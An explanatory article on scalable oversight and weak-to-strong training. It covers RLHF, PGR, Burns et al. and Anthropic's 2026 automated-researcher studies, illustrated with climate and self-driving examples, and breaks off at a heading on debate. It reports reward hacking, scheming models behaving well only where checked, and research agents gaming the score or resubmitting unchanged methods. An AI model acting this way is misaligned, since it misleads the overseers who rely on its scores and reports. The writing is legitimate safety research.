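# Weak-to-strong training and scalable oversight for AI whose effects are too complex or too slow for people to judge

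## Why some effects of AI are beyond an evaluator's judgement

Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training are two groups of methods for training AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge. Much of the training of large language models depends on an evaluator, meaning the person, group or model whose judgement of a system's output developers use to train or approve it. An evaluator can usually tell whether a recipe or a short summary is good by reading it. Advice on a carbon tax may be just as easy to read, but its quality depends on how the tax affects the economy and the atmosphere over thirty years, which the evaluator cannot learn from reading the advice.

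### How ratings become a training signal

The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that evaluators rate highly. The model writes two answers to the same request and an evaluator picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of such picks and use them to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score. In the usual formulation, the probability that the evaluator prefers answer A to answer B is

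P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means that A wins about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. At this stage the reward model does the grading, and no person reads most of the answers.

The procedure records which answer the evaluator picked, not whether that answer was better. It can tolerate some random error. If an evaluator picks the better answer 60% of the time and errs at random, better answers still score slightly higher, by about 0.4 points, and more comparisons make the estimate more precise. If the evaluator only guesses, the scores contain no information. Consistent errors are more dangerous. If an evaluator favours confident prose, for example, the reward model learns that preference as faithfully as any other, and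 training then pushes the model towards confidence. The result is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward by exploiting its errors, without doing the intended task better.

In a LessWrong post, Ansh attributes the difficulty to an assumption in ordinary machine learning that whoever labels the examples is more capable than the model learning from them. As models improve, that assumption fails more often and by a wider margin. Ansh allows that a less capable evaluator's labels may still work if the evaluator gives them only when confident, or if the real pattern in the data is easier to learn than the evaluator's particular mistakes.

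### Difficulty, systemic effects and delay

Evaluators fail for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The output may be too hard to understand. Its effect may be systemic, arising from many actions and their interactions, so that nobody can see it in any one output. Or the feedback delay (the time between a decision and reliable evidence of what it caused) may be long.

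In a 2026 example from mathematics, difficulty is almost the only obstacle to judgement. The example concerns polyhedra, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that on a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions, one can always get from one corner to another by walking along at most n − d edges. An ordinary cube has six faces in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos refuted the conjecture in 2010 with a shape that needs 1.05(n − d) steps. Attention then moved to a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, under which the number of steps for every polyhedron is at most some polynomial in n and d.

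On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a 57-page preprint in which an internal AI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). The model constructed a family of shapes in which the longest walk grows faster than any polynomial. Nobody could inspect one of these shapes. An AI system told Huiberts, who works on optimization, that the smallest has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Huiberts accepted the result without looking at the proof because it came with a certificate in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof against fixed logical rules. In September 2026, Scientific American had similarly written of another OpenAI proof, on the equations of fluid flow, that Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness".

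Lean thus supplies the ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome used to check a judgement. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture they care about, but this is much easier than following the proof. They also have to decide what the result is worth, which no certificate can settle. Huiberts thinks its practical relevance is limited, because working versions of the simplex method, the classic optimization procedure that the conjecture concerns, do not move from corner to corner in the idealized way the theorem describes.

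AI can also produce more work than an evaluator is able to check. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before the content exceeds what an expert could understand. They write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

Systemic effects can be hard to predict even when each link in the chain is easy to understand. *Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026), which calls for designing AI around planetary systems, gives an example. Warmer oceans upset the balance between predators and prey, jellyfish multiply, the swarms clog the cooling intakes of coastal power plants, and the plants shut down. An engineer who inspected the plant and an ecologist who counted the jellyfish would each have failed to predict the shutdown, however competent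 they were.

A national climate policy drafted by an AI system has all of these problems. The evaluator can check its arithmetic and legal citations. But no one can state the claim that the policy is good in a form that Lean could check, because people disagree about what good means here and because the outcome depends on how firms, voters and other governments respond. The outcome also depends on climate feedbacks. Pérez-Ortiz notes that feedbacks such as water vapour and clouds roughly double or triple the temperature response to greenhouse gases. Evidence of success would take decades to arrive, long after the developer had retired the model that wrote the draft. The most extreme cases are planetary-scale decisions, such as spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the Earth. Their effects cross borders and alter a shared system such as the climate, and there is no second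 planet for comparison.

### What an evaluator of one car would miss

Self-driving cars make the systemic obstacle concrete. Pérez-Ortiz cites an average cut of 21% in operating emissions from autonomous driving, which is smoother and better routed, but adds that autonomous electric vehicles may emit about 8% more greenhouse gas than non-autonomous ones over their whole life, once one counts manufacturing, extra use and infrastructure. The figures come from Onat, Mandouri and colleagues (2023), in *Rebound effects undermine carbon footprint reduction potential of autonomous electric vehicles*, who modelled twelve car models in use in Qatar. For cars charged with electricity from natural gas, their averages per vehicle, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, are these:

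| Phase | Non-autonomous | Autonomous | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 15.71 | 21.96 | +6.25 |
| Operation | 22.18 | 18.47 | −3.71 |
| Recycling at end of life | −6.47 | −6.63 | −0.16 |
| Whole life | about 31 | about 34 | +2.38 |

The operating saving in these results is 17%, but the same paper's abstract gives 21.2%, which Pérez-Ortiz repeats. Sensors and other components of the autonomous system account for about 2.4 of the 6.25 extra tonnes in manufacturing. The remaining 3.9 or so come from the rebound effect, in which people use a technology more because it has become more efficient or convenient. When travel is comfortable and cheap, owners drive further each year, so cars and parts wear out sooner and factories have to make replacements. Onat and colleagues list no new roads or other infrastructure in their inventory, so the 8% excludes them, despite Pérez-Ortiz's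 wording.

Suppose an AI system proposes driving software, and an evaluator rates each version by the energy one car uses on a test route. The evaluator sees a saving of 3.71 tonnes of emissions over the car's life and approves. The measurement is accurate, but RLHF on such ratings would favour software that, on these averages, raises total emissions by 2.38 tonnes per vehicle. More expertise in driving software would not help, because the missing facts concern manufacturing and the habits of future buyers. Judging the software by one car's energy use is even more misleading when the electricity is cleaner. With solar charging, whole-life emissions fall to 13.14 tonnes for the ordinary electric car and 19.01 for the autonomous one, which is about 45% higher, because there are few operating emissions left to save while the factory emissions remain.

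The 8% figure is uncertain. Fully autonomous private cars are still at the pilot stage, so Onat and colleagues estimated the extra travel by asking 330 adults how much more they would drive. Their simulation with randomly varied inputs puts the average gap nearer 28%, while cars from French and American manufacturers have lower total emissions when autonomous. Pérez-Ortiz cites forecasts of extra household driving that range from 2% to 47%. In *Automated vehicles and sustainability when considering rebound effects*, Letmathe and Paegert (2025) calculate that traffic in Germany could grow by 34–47%, depending on the area and on whether people share the cars, before combined environmental, social and time costs exceed today's. The two ranges measure slightly different things, but together they suggest that whether the overall effect is good or bad depends on behaviour that nobody has yet observed.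 An evaluator who had read every published study could tell that the one-car rating leaves out something large, but not which software to prefer with any confidence.

### Wicked problems and two proposals for the planet

Pérez-Ortiz describes such cases using a distinction that the planning scholars Rittel and Webber drew in 1973. Tame problems have stable aims and an agreed test of success, while wicked problems have neither. Turning the turbines of a wind farm to produce the most electricity is a tame problem, however difficult the calculation. In a wicked problem, people disagree about the aims and change them, each intervention alters the system, and the effects spread into other domains. People also cannot learn safely by trial and error or reliably test whether a solution worked. Pérez-Ortiz's examples are climate policy, conservation and poverty reduction. Many wicked problems also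 involve deep uncertainty, where the causes at work, the aims or the future conditions are unknown, in dispute or impossible to quantify reliably. People facing deep uncertainty have no agreed odds to use, unlike a gambler rolling a fair die.

Pérez-Ortiz argues that AI evaluation rests on assumptions that hold only for tame problems. A good score on test examples predicts good performance later if the world stays much the same, the examples are independent and the boundaries of the task are fixed. Deployment in a wicked setting can break all of these conditions. For instance, drones that reduce pesticide use may score well on the chemical load of a field. But most smallholders cannot afford them, so the technology speeds the consolidation of farms into large monocultures, which depend on heavy pesticide use. No measurement in the field would detect this.

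Her remedy, planet-centred AI, is a design philosophy and research agenda. How much of it applies depends on how well people understand a problem's causes and how far they agree about the aims. When they understand the causes but disagree about the aims, she asks designers to map the system and show the trade-offs side by side instead of merging them into one score. If they agree on the aims but don't understand the causes, she asks designers to explore many possible futures and make choices that hold up across them. When people lack both understanding and agreement, she asks for all of this, plus monitoring after deployment and plans for withdrawal. She also asks evaluators to compare an AI system with simple rules and with using no AI at all, and to check for rebound effects.

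These demands are sensible, and the comparison with no AI would have revealed the problem with the car if someone had drawn the boundary widely enough. But they leave much about supervision unresolved. Before a chart of trade-offs between efficiency, equity and resilience can serve as a training signal, someone has to choose a point on it, and Pérez-Ortiz does not say who should choose or how their choice should reach the model. She concedes that sound evaluation in wicked settings remains an open challenge and that proxies may be necessary. The plans for withdrawal also fit poorly with her own account of wicked problems, because a rollback helps only if the damage is reversible and appears in time.

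She does base the programme on a claim that evidence could refute, namely that in wicked domains, AI systems optimized for narrow objectives are more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. Testing it would mean comparing the effects of planet-centred and conventional systems on whole societies or ecosystems. That may be feasible for a city's traffic, but there is only one global climate to observe.

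In *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (2025), Gaffney, Luers and colleagues ask governments, companies and investors, more than designers, to align the development, deployment and use of AI with planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind. They worry less about the electricity data centres consume than about AI's effect on overall production and consumption. They cite the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency lowers prices, raises demand and so increases total consumption. In its summary, *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability*, the Stockholm Resilience Centre, a co-author's institute, gives the example of logistics software that reduces the emissions of each delivery while encouraging people to order more.

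Strong Earth alignment has three criteria, which apply throughout an AI system's life cycle. The system should speed the shift to sustainable production and consumption, or at least not obstruct it. It should give fair access to tools for sustainability and avoid concentrating power. It should also support social cohesion, trust and reliable information, on the grounds that societies without trust struggle to make long-term decisions. Gaffney and colleagues want states to classify AI systems as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" if they could foreseeably threaten the stability of the Earth system, and to make companies report on their business models and social effects as well as their emissions.

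To apply the word "foreseeably", a regulator must forecast systemic and delayed effects, which evaluators cannot do reliably. The comment gives no method for making or scoring such forecasts, so an evaluator who accepts the principle still has no way to find out whether a given output serves it. The comment also doesn't say what to do when the criteria conflict, for instance when a cheap, widely available tool increases consumption. Even for AI as a whole, the long-term effect on emissions is contested, according to the chapter on risks in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025). Some analyses find a net benefit for the climate if investment and policy support it, and others expect rebound effects to outweigh the gains.

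### Two families of methods

Machine learning researchers have started instead from the training signal. Ansh sorts their methods into two families. One, scalable oversight, is meant to strengthen the evaluator, usually with help from AI, enough to supervise a system that outperforms them at the task. The system may itself help, for instance by criticizing its own answers or, in debate, by arguing against a copy of itself before a less capable judge. Researchers hope that checking an answer is easier than producing one, and the help has to improve along with the system.

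Weak-to-strong training tries to get more out of a model than the evaluator's labels contain, without changing the evaluator. A strong model may already have the relevant ability from its earlier training, so faulty labels might be enough to indicate which task the evaluator wants done, and the model might then do it better than the evaluator can. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization and often measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between a lower and an upper reference score that a method closes.

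The families can be combined. In one of Ansh's examples, a human evaluator compares two answers, asks the model to criticize both, and records how confident they are in their choice. The criticism strengthens the evaluator. Training only on the confident choices, or rewarding confident predictions, is meant to help the model generalize beyond the evaluator's mistakes.

Weak-to-strong training and scalable oversight most directly address tasks that are too difficult for the evaluator. How much they help with systemic effects depends on whether any person or model involved has information about the system. The evaluator of the self-driving car could learn about rebound effects from an AI critic, because researchers have published on them, and that would improve the rating. But the critic could not provide an accurate figure for the increase in driving, and weak-to-strong training could not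 elicit one from a strong model, because the model doesn't have that information either. The same is true of any outcome decades ahead.

These methods are also hard to test. Researchers usually pick a domain where they know the right answers, hide them from everyone taking part, and see how close the method comes. A planetary-scale decision has no known right answer to compare against. Ansh proposes training and testing models in fields that are hard but easy to check, such as cryptography, and relying on the skill to carry over to fields that are hard to check, such as AI safety research. This may work to some extent, since a field that is difficult to evaluate may be no harder to work in. But Ansh expects skill to transfer more easily from cryptography to another branch of computer science than to population ethics, and climate policy is much like population ethics because its aims are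 disputed. A scheming model, meaning one that deliberately misleads its evaluators, could also tell which fields are checkable and behave well only where someone could catch it. Ansh finds it unclear how anyone could gain much confidence that weak-to-strong techniques would work on such a model, but does not think this rules out the approach.

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that scalable oversight research has made progress in limited scenarios, but that there is "no documented case" of frontier AI laboratories using such protocols in production. Laboratories do not publish everything they do, so some may use these protocols without public documentation. Less formal AI checks on AI work are common. Bodkin and colleagues describe automatic reviews of AI-written code at Anthropic, and they quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who sees no real choice but to have one copy of a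 model read what another has produced. These checks may catch errors, but the person who approves the work can still understand no more of it than before.

Bodkin and colleagues propose audits to prevent this. Independent auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without AI assistance, and work on it would stop if those people could not. The audits would help with difficulty and volume but would largely miss systemic effects, since a team could explain every line of its driving software and still not know how much further people would drive.

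## Weak models training stronger ones, 2023 to 2026

Weak-to-strong training began with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study at OpenAI of what happens when people train AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers put a small language model in the human evaluator's place and trained a much larger model on the small model's faulty answers. They knew the right answers to the tasks, so they could measure how well the larger model did. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

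### The 2023 design

The procedure relies on finetuning, or training an existing model further on a particular task. The researchers finetune a small model on correct labels, which gives them a competent but fallible teacher. The teacher labels new examples, and the researchers finetune a large model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's score is the ceiling, meant to show the best the large model can do on the task.

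The performance gap recovered uses the teacher's score as its lower reference and the ceiling as its upper one:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 of the 20 available points, so PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the faulty labels worked as well as correct ones.

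PGR can make performance look better than it is. In this example, a student with a PGR of 1 would still get one question in five wrong. Because the lower reference is the teacher's score, a positive PGR also doesn't prove that the teacher's labels helped the student. Burns and colleagues found that on chess puzzles, some students with very weak teachers performed worse than the same large models had before finetuning.

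The experiment also needs correct labels to train the teacher, train the ceiling model and score the student. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have such labels for tasks that people cannot evaluate. They also checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of those checks.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

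For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues turned 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions. Students almost always beat their teachers. Even very large students trained by very small teachers recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

A change to the training objective, the auxiliary confidence loss, raised these figures considerably. Training normally minimizes the cross-entropy, CE, a penalty that grows as the student's probabilities move away from the label. The confidence loss adds a penalty for moving away from the student's own best guess:

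L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, g)

Here w is the teacher's probability that the answer is yes, f is the student's, and g is f rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α sets how much the student's own guess counts. Minimizing L is equivalent to training on one blended label, (1 − α)w + αg. If w is 0.3, f is 0.8 and α is 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. Training then raises the student's probability of yes, even though the teacher's was below 0.5. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the teacher's labels had the most influence at the start, before the student had learned what the task was.

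With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), this means that a teacher at the level of GPT-2 (a model from 2019) could train GPT-4 to perform somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The confidence loss helped little, and sometimes did harm, when the student was not much larger than the teacher. It also used some information about the answers as a whole, because the researchers chose the rounding threshold so that half of the guesses in each batch came out as yes, which suited datasets that they had balanced in advance. This choice of threshold made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few.

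In the chess experiments, models had to name the best first move in puzzles from lichess.org. With the smallest teachers, PGR was close to zero. It could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but for any given teacher it fell as the student grew, which is a bad sign for supervising ever stronger systems. Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by bootstrapping, in which the small model trained a slightly larger one, which trained a larger one still, and so on up to the largest student. Bootstrapping gave small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

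Burns and colleagues tested reward modelling, the step of RLHF in which a model learns to predict evaluators' preferences, on comparisons OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers also cheated by using the correct labels to decide when to stop training, students recovered 30% to 40% of the gap.

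This was the weakest of the results and the most relevant to how developers train chatbots. The ground truth in a ChatGPT comparison is the answer that a human rater preferred. A student with a PGR of 1 would have recovered human preferences completely, which is useful if raters can recognize good answers. But it would have learned nothing about whether a recommended policy works, because the raters did not know that.

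### Why a student can beat its teacher

With unlimited examples, a student that simply fitted its teacher's labels would copy the teacher exactly, including its mistakes, and PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw the start of this when the student was much larger than the teacher. The student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, well before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, but finding the peak required the correct labels.

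Burns and colleagues credit the gains to abilities that the student already has from pretraining, the training on large amounts of text before finetuning. One test that supports this used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the correct answers. On the original large model, the probe was right 72% of the time. After the model was finetuned on weak labels, a new probe was right 78% of the time, while full finetuning on correct labels gave 82%. So the faulty labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations. Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

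Theorists have since tried to work out when this should happen. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) represent the true concept as a direction v in a high-dimensional space, and the student as another direction, w, which training gradually turns. Without pretraining, w starts in a random direction, which in such a space is almost perpendicular to v. Yao and colleagues show that for sufficiently hard concepts the student then makes no progress, even with correct labels. They represent pretraining as finding the strongest pattern in unlabelled data. If that pattern lies close enough to v, the student starts in a region where each training step tends to pull it towards v more strongly than the teacher's errors pull it away.

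Inside that region, they bound the student's expected squared distance from the truth after T steps. Leaving out a term that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, the bound is

q^T × D₀ + (1 − q^T) × D∞

where q is slightly less than 1, D₀ is set by the edge of the region and D∞ is a floor. As training continues, q^T shrinks and the bound moves from D₀ down to D∞. The floor contains a term proportional to the square of the teacher's systematic error, so more training on the same labels cannot remove that part. A student within the bound beats any teacher that lies further from the truth. The guarantee has conditions. The pretraining data must contain a detectable pattern, the pattern must be relevant to the task, and the teacher's bias must be small enough.

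Yao and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in real language models. They used snapshots saved during pretraining, 154 from Pythia and 317 from OLMo, two models with about seven billion parameters each. Smaller models from the same families, with about one billion parameters, served as teachers, and the task was to predict which answers people find helpful or harmless. Students made from the earliest snapshots failed to beat their teachers, but those made from later ones succeeded. Performance then levelled off, which Yao and colleagues attribute to noise in the weak labels.

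They also found that a linear probe's accuracy on a snapshot predicted how well the resulting student would do, with an R² of about 0.90 in the best case. Their students were linear classifiers attached to a frozen model, which makes this result less surprising. This test would be of limited use for judging policies, because measuring a probe's accuracy requires correct labels.

Awano and Suzuki (2026) give a more detailed account of elicitation in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They assume that pretraining has narrowed each task's feature down to a small subspace of s dimensions within a larger space of d dimensions, but has not identified the exact direction. A weak teacher that specializes in one task supplies the direction for that task. The number of training steps grows roughly as s^(3/2), regardless of d, so the narrowing done in pretraining greatly reduces the training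 needed. In a simulation with s = 128 and d = 1,024, the suitably initialized neurons for the target task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the true direction, where 1 is perfect, and the neurons for another task kept what they had learned.

The proof covers only two-layer networks, and only the training of the first layer. The upper limit it guarantees for the student's error on the target task cannot fall below a level that includes the teacher's own error. Awano and Suzuki use "stronger" in a narrow sense, meaning that the student learns the task while keeping other abilities that the specialized teacher never had.

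A student can also improve on its teacher without knowing anything extra. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses students that train for fewer steps than their teachers, and proves that under certain conditions this limitation filters out some of the teacher's noise, so the students make smaller errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups existing explanations by whether they give the student greater capacity, heavier regularization (a restraint on how closely a model fits its data) or early stopping. It then examines a student with none of these advantages, which has the same capacity and training rule as its teacher and learns only from new examples labelled by the teacher.

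If officials rate policies, filtering noise from their ratings would help only where their errors are random. If they all leave out the same consequence, the student model could account for it only if it had already learned about it.

### Two reasons the experiment may be too easy

Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their experiment differs from people supervising a superhuman system. The first concerns imitation. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Such a model could satisfy its training by giving the answer it predicts the evaluator would give, instead of using its own better knowledge. The student models of 2023 had no comparable practice in predicting the mistakes of small language models. Imitation may therefore have been harder for them than it will be for a model trained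 by people, which would make the measured PGR too optimistic.

The other concerns the students' pretraining data. GPT-4's very probably included simple science questions much like those in one of the test datasets, along with people's answers. With those examples of human-level performance already in pretraining, the weak labels only had to bring the ability out. There would be no such examples of a superhuman ability, because no person has ever demonstrated one. Burns and colleagues expect such abilities to be harder to elicit.

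Burns and colleagues offer some evidence that elicitation does not depend entirely on examples. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach much better vision models that had learned from images alone, without labels. The students clearly outperformed AlexNet. This is encouraging, but the images they had learned from did show the objects they later had to classify. Burns and colleagues also suggest having third-graders supervise the strongest models, to see whether human errors lead to similar results.

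### Nine agents and a single score

According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which ran the 2023 experiment, had the larger aim of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that would do the research needed to make other AI systems do what people want. The team later collapsed, and Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, now heads alignment science at Anthropic. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner helped write both the 2023 paper and a study Anthropic published in April 2026, in which AI agents did research on weak-to-strong training.

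In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for a PGR score as often as they liked.

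Two of the human authors had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total and costing about $18,000 in computing and model use. The different starting points mattered. When the agents all began without a direction, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

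One of the agents' methods, the EM posterior method, had a PGR of 0.78 and shows how a student can learn from an unreliable teacher. It is named after expectation–maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model to the estimates. The method treats which reply is better as the hidden quantity and the teacher's label as imperfect evidence about it.

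The method begins by prompting the strong model, before any finetuning, to choose between two replies, A and B. Repeating the question in several wordings, with the replies in both orders, makes the answer more stable and gives a prior probability that A is better. The method then estimates how often the teacher picks A when A is better and when B is better. These rates vary by example, depending on factors such as the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model picked the same reply.

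Suppose the strong model gives reply A a probability of 0.3, and the teacher says A. On examples of this kind the teacher says A with probability 0.7 if A really is better and 0.4 if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives

P(A is better | label A) = (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.21 / 0.49 ≈ 0.43

The label has raised the probability of A from 0.30 to 0.43, but B is still more likely, so the method overrides the teacher's label. If the same label had come from a more reliable teacher, one that chose A with probability 0.9 when A was better and 0.1 when it wasn't, it would have raised the probability to 0.79 and the method would have kept it. The student trains on the corrected probabilities. Its new predictions help re-estimate the teacher's reliability, and the method then corrects the labels again, for two rounds in all.

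The calculation depends on the strong model's prior being informative, because the method has no correct labels from which to estimate the teacher's error rates. If the strong model is confidently wrong, the method will treat the teacher as unreliable and discard correct labels. The PGR score could expose this failure on chat data because Wen and colleagues had the correct answers.

### How far the agents' methods transferred

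The winning method's score of 0.97 probably overstates how well it would do on new data, because submissions were unlimited. Wen and colleagues say that their test set had in effect become a validation set, the data researchers use to choose among methods. The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, some of which bypassed the teacher completely. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified those entries.

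The better evidence comes from new tasks. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to checking mathematics and computer code, adjusting settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human baseline was about half as high. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It depended heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

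A trial on a production model was less successful. Wen and colleagues used the EM posterior method to train Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which replies were more helpful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute the failure to the prior. When they asked the base model to choose A or B outright, its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They tried only this simple way of asking and suspect that letting the model reason first might work better. The trial therefore leaves open whether the method can work on large models, but it shows that a high PGR on one pair of small models is weak evidence about another pair, even when the task is almost the same.

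Anthropic says it chose this problem because success has a single, objective measure, which most alignment problems lack. It also suggests that if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many domains, developers could use those methods to train agents to judge progress on tasks that are hard to verify. This plan depends on the methods transferring from tasks with correct answers to tasks without them, but the experiment tested transfer only between tasks with correct answers.

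### The August 2026 follow-up

Anthropic's next experiment dropped the weak teacher and PGR. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and revealing private information. Public benchmarks already existed for each. The score on a benchmark was the fraction of the gap between the model's result before training and a perfect result that the agents closed, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closed half the gap. The agents had to improve the model on three to five benchmarks at once, and the overall score was the geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement.

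Chen and colleagues made other changes in response to the problems of April. They kept an additional benchmark hidden from the agents, and a separate model read the agents' code before each training run and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and tried the winning methods on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the leading method also scored better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The team later reviewed 1,601 attempts and flagged 2.4% as cheating, mostly cases where an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

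The comparison with people was larger than in April but still unequal. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures the researchers worked on. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison.

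One part of the study comes close to the original weak-to-strong question. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with some 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The scores came from an automated audit that simulates adversarial conversations, so success did not depend on Sonnet 5's own judgement of what was safe. The two models were also much closer in capability than GPT-2 and GPT-4, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index.

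The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), claims slightly less. Its title omits "reliably", and it says the methods "largely" preserve general capability. It also contrasts failures that benchmarks can measure with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. The follow-up is stronger evidence than the April experiment that agents can improve a model against a good measure, but it provides little evidence about training a model when nobody has such a measure.

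### Policies without an answer key

Suppose a government wanted a model to assess designs for a carbon tax. Officials could label several thousand proposals as good or bad, and developers could finetune a strong model on the labels, hoping it would notice what the officials had missed. But they could not train a ceiling model or calculate PGR, because they would have to know how each proposal would have turned out over thirty years, including the many that no government adopted. They also could not have agents search for a better training method, as Anthropic did, because the agents would have no score to improve.

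Researchers might test the approach on old policies with known results. But the strong model's training data probably includes those results, so a high PGR could mean only that the labels helped it recall them. Using policies introduced after the training data ends would avoid this problem, but only their early effects would be known. Even a perfect test on past taxes would not show how well the method works on a policy unlike any of them.

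It is unclear whether any model has latent knowledge of how an unprecedented policy would turn out, but a strong model may well have relevant knowledge that the officials lack. It has read about how firms respond to energy prices, how exemptions shift production abroad and why earlier governments abandoned unpopular taxes. It might combine these facts and recognize that one clause would undermine a proposal. Training on weak labels could plausibly bring out that kind of understanding. For some parts of the assessment, such as whether a proposal's emissions accounts leave out an industry, developers could check the answers and measure PGR as usual.

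But the outcome itself depends on elections, inventions and decisions by other governments that have not happened yet, so the student could offer at most a well-founded set of probabilities. Even those would be hard to elicit, for the reason Burns and colleagues give about imitation. Writing about an untried policy consists of predictions and arguments, so a model trained on all of it may represent "informed people expect this to work" more clearly than "this would work". Labels from informed officials fit the first idea at least as well as the second, so training on them does not favor the second.

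The student would learn the officials' shared errors especially easily. Burns and colleagues found in early experiments that students generalized better when the teacher's errors were hard to imitate. The omission in the self-driving car example is easy to imitate because evaluators who count only the energy used on the road apply a simple, consistent rule. A student able to account for rebound effects might still learn to follow that rule as the one its evaluators wanted.

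Methods that let the student override its teacher's labels would not solve this. In the EM example, let A mean that a new tax would work. The strong model gives A a probability of 0.3, officials label the tax good, and the method raises the probability only to 0.43, so it rejects the label. Rejecting the label is valuable if the 0.3 reflects a sound understanding of how firms behave, but it discards a correct judgement if the 0.3 reflects a large volume of sceptical commentary. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and only the outcome, decades later, could show which had happened. The confidence loss has the same weakness, because it reinforces the student's best guess whether or not that guess is right.

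Chen and colleagues face a shorter version of this delay in their own field. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each training run took about half an hour, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. They propose looking for early measurements that take few resources and reliably predict the later results, which take many more. Such measurements are even more necessary for a thirty-year policy, but someone must first observe enough of the later results to learn which measurements are reliable.

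## Two models argue before a weaker judge

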